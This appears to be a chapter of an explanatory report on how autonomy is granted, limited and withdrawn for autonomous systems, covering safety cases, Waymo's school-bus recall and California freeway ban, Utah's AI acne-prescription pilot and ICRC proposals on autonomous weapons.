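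Others object to using averages at all. *AI vs. Human Drivers* presents an argument that compares robotaxis to a new cancer drug. If a patient dies in a trial, the manufacturer can't escape the rules by pointing out that people die of cancer anyway. Schneier, who wrote the piece, found this argument and the statistical one equally compelling. The comparison is a good reason for careful trials and for investigating each failure, but a weaker reason for keeping robotaxis off the road, since regulators do approve drugs with new side effects when the benefits are large enough. Unlike patients in a trial, construction workers beside a freeway haven't agreed to take part, though they haven't agreed to share the road with drunk drivers either.

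The statistical argument is weakest when people can keep the benefit without the new failure. The average compares having Waymo's cars with not having them, but those are rarely the only choices. In November 2026, California barred the cars from freeways but let them continue on surface streets. Waymo's safety figures come from surface streets, so the restriction keeps nearly all of the proven benefit. Fewer injuries at city junctions can justify some odd behaviour there, but not driving into a freeway construction zone.

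## How autonomy is granted, limited and withdrawn in practice

A regulator who allows robotaxis on city streets but not on freeways has to judge which driving conditions the safety evidence covers. Engineers in several industries present such evidence in a safety case, a structured argument that a system's risk is acceptable for a particular use in a particular environment. Britain began requiring safety cases for offshore oil platforms in the early 1990s, after a fire on the Piper Alpha platform killed 167 people, and still requires them. California now requires them for driverless cars.

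### How a safety case works

A safety case starts with a broad claim and divides it into smaller ones until evidence can support each of them. Hawkins, Alexander and colleagues (2026), in *Guidance on the Safety Assurance of Autonomous Systems in Complex Environments (SACE)*, provide a template for machines that make decisions without direct human control. The broadest claim is that the system is sufficiently safe throughout its operational life. It divides into two:

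- The system is sufficiently safe inside its operating context, which combines its operating domain with the things it does on its own there and the scenarios it will meet.
- The system remains sufficiently safe outside that context.

To support the claim that the system is safe inside its context, engineers list hazardous scenarios and write a safe operating concept, which sets out how the system must behave so that those scenarios don't cause harm. For example, a robotaxi might encounter deep water on the road, so the concept might forbid it from entering water above a certain depth. Engineers then turn the concept into requirements for each part of the car and support each requirement with evidence, such as tests of how well the sensors judge depth.

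All of these steps depend on the list of scenarios, so Hawkins and colleagues want a separate argument for trusting it. In an open domain, that argument has to rest on how the engineers searched for scenarios and how many surprises their tests were still producing. A reviewer with limited time should probably read that argument first.

The claim about safety outside the context covers planned changes, as when a person takes over, and unplanned ones, as when snow falls on a car built for dry roads. Engineers have to show that the system recognises the boundary, crosses it safely in both directions, and keeps risk low on the other side. Even rare excursions can matter. Suppose a car drives 1 mile in 1,000 outside its domain and is 200 times as dangerous there. If its risk per mile inside the domain is 1, its average risk is

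0.999 × 1 + 0.001 × 200 ≈ 1.2

so a sixth of the harm comes from a thousandth of the miles.

But recognising the boundary would not have helped the Waymo that tried to overtake a moving police roadblock, because the company intended it to drive on that kind of road.

SACE takes the definition of "sufficiently safe" as given, partly because people may tolerate a different level of risk from a machine than from a person. It also covers only work done before deployment and concentrates on one system at a time. A safety case for a single Waymo could correctly show that waiting for a remote worker is safe without accounting for the queue that forms when hundreds of cars wait at once.

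A safety case can also mislead the people who write it. In 2006 a British Nimrod patrol aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan, killing all 14 people on board. Charles Haddon-Cave's official 2009 review found that the aircraft's safety case had missed serious dangers, and that the people involved had widely assumed the Nimrod was safe anyway. Having an independent reviewer try to refute the safety case provides some protection.

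### The same questions in three fields

Driving, medicine and weapons have very different rules, but the same four questions apply to each. The table briefly answers them for California's robotaxis, a Utah pilot program in which an AI prescribes acne treatments, and autonomous weapons under a proposal by the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC). The proposal is not law, but the other two systems already operate under the rules described.

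| | Robotaxis in California | Acne prescriptions in Utah | Weapons under the ICRC's proposal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which conditions are fixed? | The operating domain in the permit | One complaint and a short list of topical drugs | Targets, duration, area and situations of use |
| What evidence is there? | A safety case and test miles | Doctors' reviews of the AI's decisions | Each state's own tests and legal review |
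| Who can stop the system? | The company or the state | A doctor at first, later the company or the state | A person supervising the weapon |
| What happens when a gap appears? | The state can restrict driving until it accepts a fix | A doctor may find it in a review | The supervisor has to notice and deactivate the weapon in time |

### Permission to drive

No US federal agency tests whether an automated car drives well before it goes into service. According to The Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *Waymo cars ignored stopped school buses in Atlanta* (2025), NHTSA does not approve new vehicle technology in advance, and manufacturers certify their own compliance with its standards. Those standards mostly concern equipment, such as brakes and airbags. NHTSA has encouraged companies to submit safety self-assessments for nearly a decade, but these submissions are voluntary and tend to be high-level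 descriptions, according to the law firm Covington's summary, *California's New AV Rules Open Door to Heavy-Duty Deployment* (2026). NHTSA's main powers apply once cars are in service, when it can demand crash reports, investigate defects and order recalls.

Many other countries, including Japan and the members of the European Union, use rules from the United Nations Economic Commission for Europe (UNECE). Under these rules, an authority must approve a type of vehicle before anyone sells it. UNECE's Regulation 157, adopted in 2020, covers cars that keep their lane without the driver's attention. The system may operate only on roads that ban pedestrians and cyclists and have a physical barrier between opposing traffic. The system's maximum speed was 60 kilometres per hour at first and has been 130 since January 2023. If the driver ignores a request to take over, the car normally waits at least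 ten seconds and then brings itself to a stop.

These conditions keep many unlisted things off the road, but not construction workers or police roadblocks. Regulation 157 also forbids the system from causing collisions that are "reasonably foreseeable and preventable". After a crash caused by a specification gap, people would have to decide whether the designers should have foreseen what they left out. UNECE has since drawn up a broader regulation for automated driving, based on a safety case, an audit of the manufacturer's safety management, and monitoring in service.

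Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 requires safety principles under which self-driving cars will be at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers. This standard is stricter than matching the average driver, but harder to check because mileage data on careful and competent drivers is lacking. A company must answer for how each authorised car drives, and the government can suspend or withdraw the authorisation. In June 2025 the government said it expected the full system in the second half of 2027, with pilots of driverless taxis from spring 2026.

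California has its own permits. The state's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) announced new rules on 28 April 2026 (California DMV, *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit*, 2026). They require the maker of an ordinary driverless car to test it for 50,000 miles with a safety driver and another 50,000 without one before applying to carry the public.

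Those miles can expose gross faults but reveal little about how often a car crashes. In the IIHS study, human drivers had 4.06 crashes worth reporting per million miles, or about 0.4 per 100,000. A car that crashed five times as often would still have a 13 percent chance of completing the 100,000 test miles without one.

Regulators therefore rely mostly on the safety case. California DMV's *Article 3.8. Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles* requires it to address broken components, hazards that arise when nothing has broken, AI, cybersecurity and daily operations. The department asks companies to describe how their evidence supports the case, not to submit all of it, because the full evidence may be highly technical and voluminous, as California DMV's *Final Statement of Reasons* (2026) explains. The department can still ask for more evidence and consult outside experts. The rules require that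 a car pose no "unreasonable risk" but, as Covington points out, don't define the term.

Companies must also certify that their cars cannot drive themselves outside the operating domain in their application. A map can enforce this limit for roads and districts. If the weather moves outside the domain, the car must first detect the change and then, if it has no driver, get itself somewhere safe. SACE covers this in the part of the argument about operation outside the context.

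### The school-bus recall

On 22 September 2025, a Waymo slowed to 5 miles per hour for a school bus, then drove on before the bus had retracted its stop arm. In its recall report to NHTSA, Waymo described this as the first known event caused by a defect in its software. Its cars had long had features to keep them from obstructing buses and other priority vehicles. A release dated 20 August changed how the cars predicted other road users' behavior. After that, the software could classify a car that had stopped for a school bus as an obstruction and move it off.

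Keeping out of a bus's way is a good rule except when the law requires cars to stand still. The two goals had apparently coexisted until an update to another part of the software brought them into conflict. This supports Koopman's view that companies should restart their mileage counts after major updates, since experience with the old version gave no warning of the conflict.

NHTSA opened an investigation on 17 October in response to media reports, according to its *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025). Waymo installed a fix in all the affected cars between 5 and 17 November. On 20 November, the Austin school district asked the company to stop driving while pupils were getting on and off buses, until it could guarantee that its cars would obey the law. Tanya Topka, the head of NHTSA's defects office, wrote to ask whether Waymo had complied. It had not, and a district official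 told CBS News that the company had refused (*U.S. expands investigation into Waymo over robotaxis driving around stopped school buses*, 2025). Texas has barred local authorities from regulating automated vehicles since 2017, so the district had little power to make Waymo stop.

Waymo filed the recall on 10 December, when all 3,067 cars already had the new software. This kind of recall records the defect and the remedy, without taking any cars off the road, so that NHTSA can later check whether the remedy worked.

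Waymo's cars continued to pass school buses, though not always for the same reason. According to NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary account, an empty Waymo correctly stopped for a school bus in Austin on 12 January 2026. It then sent a question to its fallback, a remote worker in Michigan, about whether this was a school bus with active signals. The worker wrongly answered "No", and the car drove past the extended stop arms. Five human drivers also passed the bus.

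On 6 November 2026, NHTSA opened a recall query, an investigation into whether a remedy was adequate. The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026) reports that the query covers 2,895 vehicles and that most of the known violations happened after Waymo had finished installing the fix.

The figure shows that the fix didn't end the problem, but it doesn't show that the fix was useless. Waymo finished installing it about three months after the faulty release, and the query came almost a year later. If the cars had kept passing buses at a constant rate throughout, about four fifths of the incidents would have come after the fix.

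Waymo says it has received no citations over school buses since March 2026. It received 12 for this defect between 25 September and 14 November 2025, or almost two a week, so several school months without one are unlikely to be luck. But a citation requires someone to see the violation, and districts without bus cameras may miss many.

NHTSA also has to find out how many causes the incidents had. Waymo's engineers found the defect while studying an increase in how often its cars passed school buses, which implies that some had done so before the increase. Atlanta's school district had counted six cases since May 2025, and any before the August release must have had another cause. The recall report linked 12 citations to the defect, while Austin alone had counted 20 violations by 1 December. Waymo may well have fixed the defect it described without fixing everything that makes its cars pass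 school buses.

### Keeping Waymo off the freeway

Until 2026, California's DMV could only suspend or revoke a robotaxi company's permit when its cars caused problems, according to the California Assembly Transportation Committee's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle's April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026). When Cruise's cars blocked emergency crews and hit a fire engine in August 2023, the department didn't want to ban them, so it persuaded the company to halve its fleet. After a Cruise car dragged a pedestrian in a crash that October, the department withdrew the company's driverless permit.

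Under the new rules, the department can limit the number of cars, the areas and types of road they use, their hours, or the weather they drive in. It can also require a person in the car. The department can therefore remove only the part of a system's autonomy that has caused trouble.

The department used this power in November. On the 5th, three Waymos entered a closed construction zone on Route 101, and on the 6th another tried to pass highway patrol cars that were slowing traffic on Interstate 280. *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* (Potter, 2026) reports that an officer swerved in front of that car to make it slow down. On the 11th the department barred Waymo's driverless cars from California's freeways as an "imminent hazard", and the order became public on the 17th. Waymo then also paused its freeway rides in other states, where the department has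 no authority.

Waymo took its cars off freeways in May because of construction zones. In its recall filing with NHTSA (2026), it reported that it began installing new software on 16 June and returning cars to freeways on 25 June. Waymo imposed that pause itself and decided when to end it. California's later ban will last until Waymo demonstrates to the department that it has taken "effective corrective actions", according to The Straits Times' *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways*.

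The department has not published a number that would count as a demonstration. Closed lanes encountered would be a better measure than miles driven, because most freeway miles contain no closed lanes. If the old software wrongly entered 1 in every 500 closed lanes it came to, the new software would have to handle about 1,500 without a mistake to show, with 95 percent confidence, that it was better. The test should also include as many kinds of closure as possible. Because Waymo is now testing on freeways with specialists at the wheel, somebody has to judge what the car would have done each time a specialist intervened.

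Other new rules address harms that crash statistics leave out. Companies must answer emergency crews' calls within 30 seconds. During San Francisco's power cut, one dispatcher spent 53 minutes on hold. Local officials can also declare an emergency zone electronically, and the company then has two minutes to direct its cars to leave. Officials don't have to explain the emergency, so this works even for hazards that no car can recognise, provided there is a working connection.

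### The first 500 acne patients

On 5 October 2026, Utah began a pilot in which an AI from Nolla Health issues new prescriptions for acne without a visit to a doctor. *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (Becker's Hospital Review, 2026) describes the conditions. The AI can choose only from a short list of topical treatments. A physician approves every prescription for the first 100 patients, reviews the decisions afterwards for the next 400, and then checks a weekly sample.

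The short list is probably the most important safeguard. It excludes isotretinoin, an oral drug that can cause severe birth defects. Creams and gels mostly cause dry or irritated skin, and patients can stop using them. Serious allergic reactions are possible but rare. The system therefore does well on the criterion that harm should be small or reversible.

The reviews can reveal common mistakes but not rare ones. The table shows the chance that a mistake turns up at least once, assuming it affects patients at random and the doctor always recognises it.

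| How often the AI makes the mistake | In the first 100 patients | In the first 500 patients |
|---|---|---|
| 1 patient in 20 | 99% | Almost 100% |
| 1 in 100 | 63% | 99% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 10% | 39% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 1% | 5% |

If the doctors find no errors in any of the 500 cases, the zero-failure bound on the AI's error rate is 0.6 percent. The evidence is much weaker for small groups of patients. For example, doctors avoid some topical acne drugs in pregnancy. If 1 patient in 50 is pregnant, the first 500 will include about ten pregnant patients, and ten correct decisions would show only that the error rate among them is below about 26 percent.

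The value of the weekly samples depends on their size. Suppose the AI writes 1,000 prescriptions a week and doctors check 20. Each faulty prescription has a 2 percent chance of review, so on average about 50 patients will receive one by the time a doctor reviews one. If the mistake affects 1 patient in 1,000, that takes about a year. This may be tolerable for irritated skin, but it would be reckless for a drug that could kill. Doctors could improve the scheme with little extra work by adding unusual patients to the random sample and by returning to full review whenever the company changes the AI or the list of drugs.

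Larger samples would not catch errors caused by gaps in the questionnaire, because a reviewer who sees only the patient's photographs and answers has the same information as the AI. If the questionnaire left out pregnancy, both could approve the wrong drug, and the reviewer would record the decision as correct. Acne treatments also take weeks to work, so if patients sign up quickly, the AI could pass its 500th case before anyone knows how the first hundred turned out. The pilot therefore needs to follow patients as well as check prescriptions.

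A doctor can prevent a bad prescription for the first 100 patients, but after that can only correct one once it has been issued. For an ointment, a correction a few days late is usually good enough.

### Limits on autonomous weapons

Once a weapon has fired, it is too late to correct it. The ICRC defines an autonomous weapon as one that selects targets and applies force to them without human intervention. After someone activates it, the weapon attacks when its sensors detect a match with a target profile, such as the shape and heat of a tank. That person doesn't choose the particular target and may not know exactly when or where the weapon will strike.

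A target profile is an environment model, so it can have the same gaps as other environment models. A tank whose crew is trying to surrender still matches a tank's profile. The law protects the crew, but a weapon that cannot represent surrender will attack them.

In 2021 the ICRC called for binding international rules. It wanted to ban autonomous weapons whose effects people can't sufficiently predict, and those that target people. For all others it proposed four kinds of limit:

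- **Targets:** only objects that are military by nature.
- **Duration, area and scale:** small enough for people to exercise judgement over a specific attack.
- **Situations of use:** for example, only places without civilians or civilian objects.
- **Supervision:** a person who can intervene and deactivate the weapon in time.

Time and area matter because they determine how many unforeseen things a weapon will meet. Suppose that, on average, one civilian vehicle matching the target profile crosses each 100 square kilometres per day. A weapon that searches 100 square kilometres for a day has a 63 percent chance of meeting at least one. If it searches 10 square kilometres for an hour, the chance is about 0.4 percent. The other assumptions are also more likely to stay true during a shorter search. A commander may know that a valley has no civilians in it this morning, but not that none will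 return by next week.

The United States and Russia have resisted binding rules, and India has called them premature. One of their main arguments is that existing law already applies. Commanders must distinguish soldiers from civilians and avoid excessive civilian harm whatever weapon they use, and many states must review the legality of new weapons before adopting them. These duties exist, but the law doesn't specify how much a commander must know about what a weapon will hit, and each state reviews its own weapons, usually in secret. The ICRC's limits would make the general duties more specific.

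The United States has also argued that autonomous functions could make attacks more precise and spare civilians. This resembles the argument that robotaxis are safer than the average driver. It could be right for some weapons, but no public record like Waymo's exists for them. Even a good record might not hold in battle, because an enemy can change its behaviour that day, as Parnas argued about missile defence. Opponents of binding rules also worry that an enemy would ignore them, or would jam the radio links that human supervision relies on. Jamming is a real problem for the limit on supervision, but less of a problem for limits on time and area, which a weapon can enforce with its own clock and navigation system if those still work.

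On 21 November 2026, after 13 years of discussion, governments at a UN arms conference in Geneva agreed to start developing international rules on autonomous weapons. According to The Science Diplomat's *U.N. advances autonomous weapons rules without committing to a treaty* (2026), experts have two years to draft a text, and governments have not decided whether it will be legally binding. The United States had proposed a five-year path to a nonbinding agreement. The conference works by consensus, so a few determined states could weaken or block the text.

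A binding text would still be hard to enforce. Inspectors can count missiles, but they can't tell by looking at a drone whether it waits for a person's approval before it attacks. Even if it does, its owner could remove that step with a software update.
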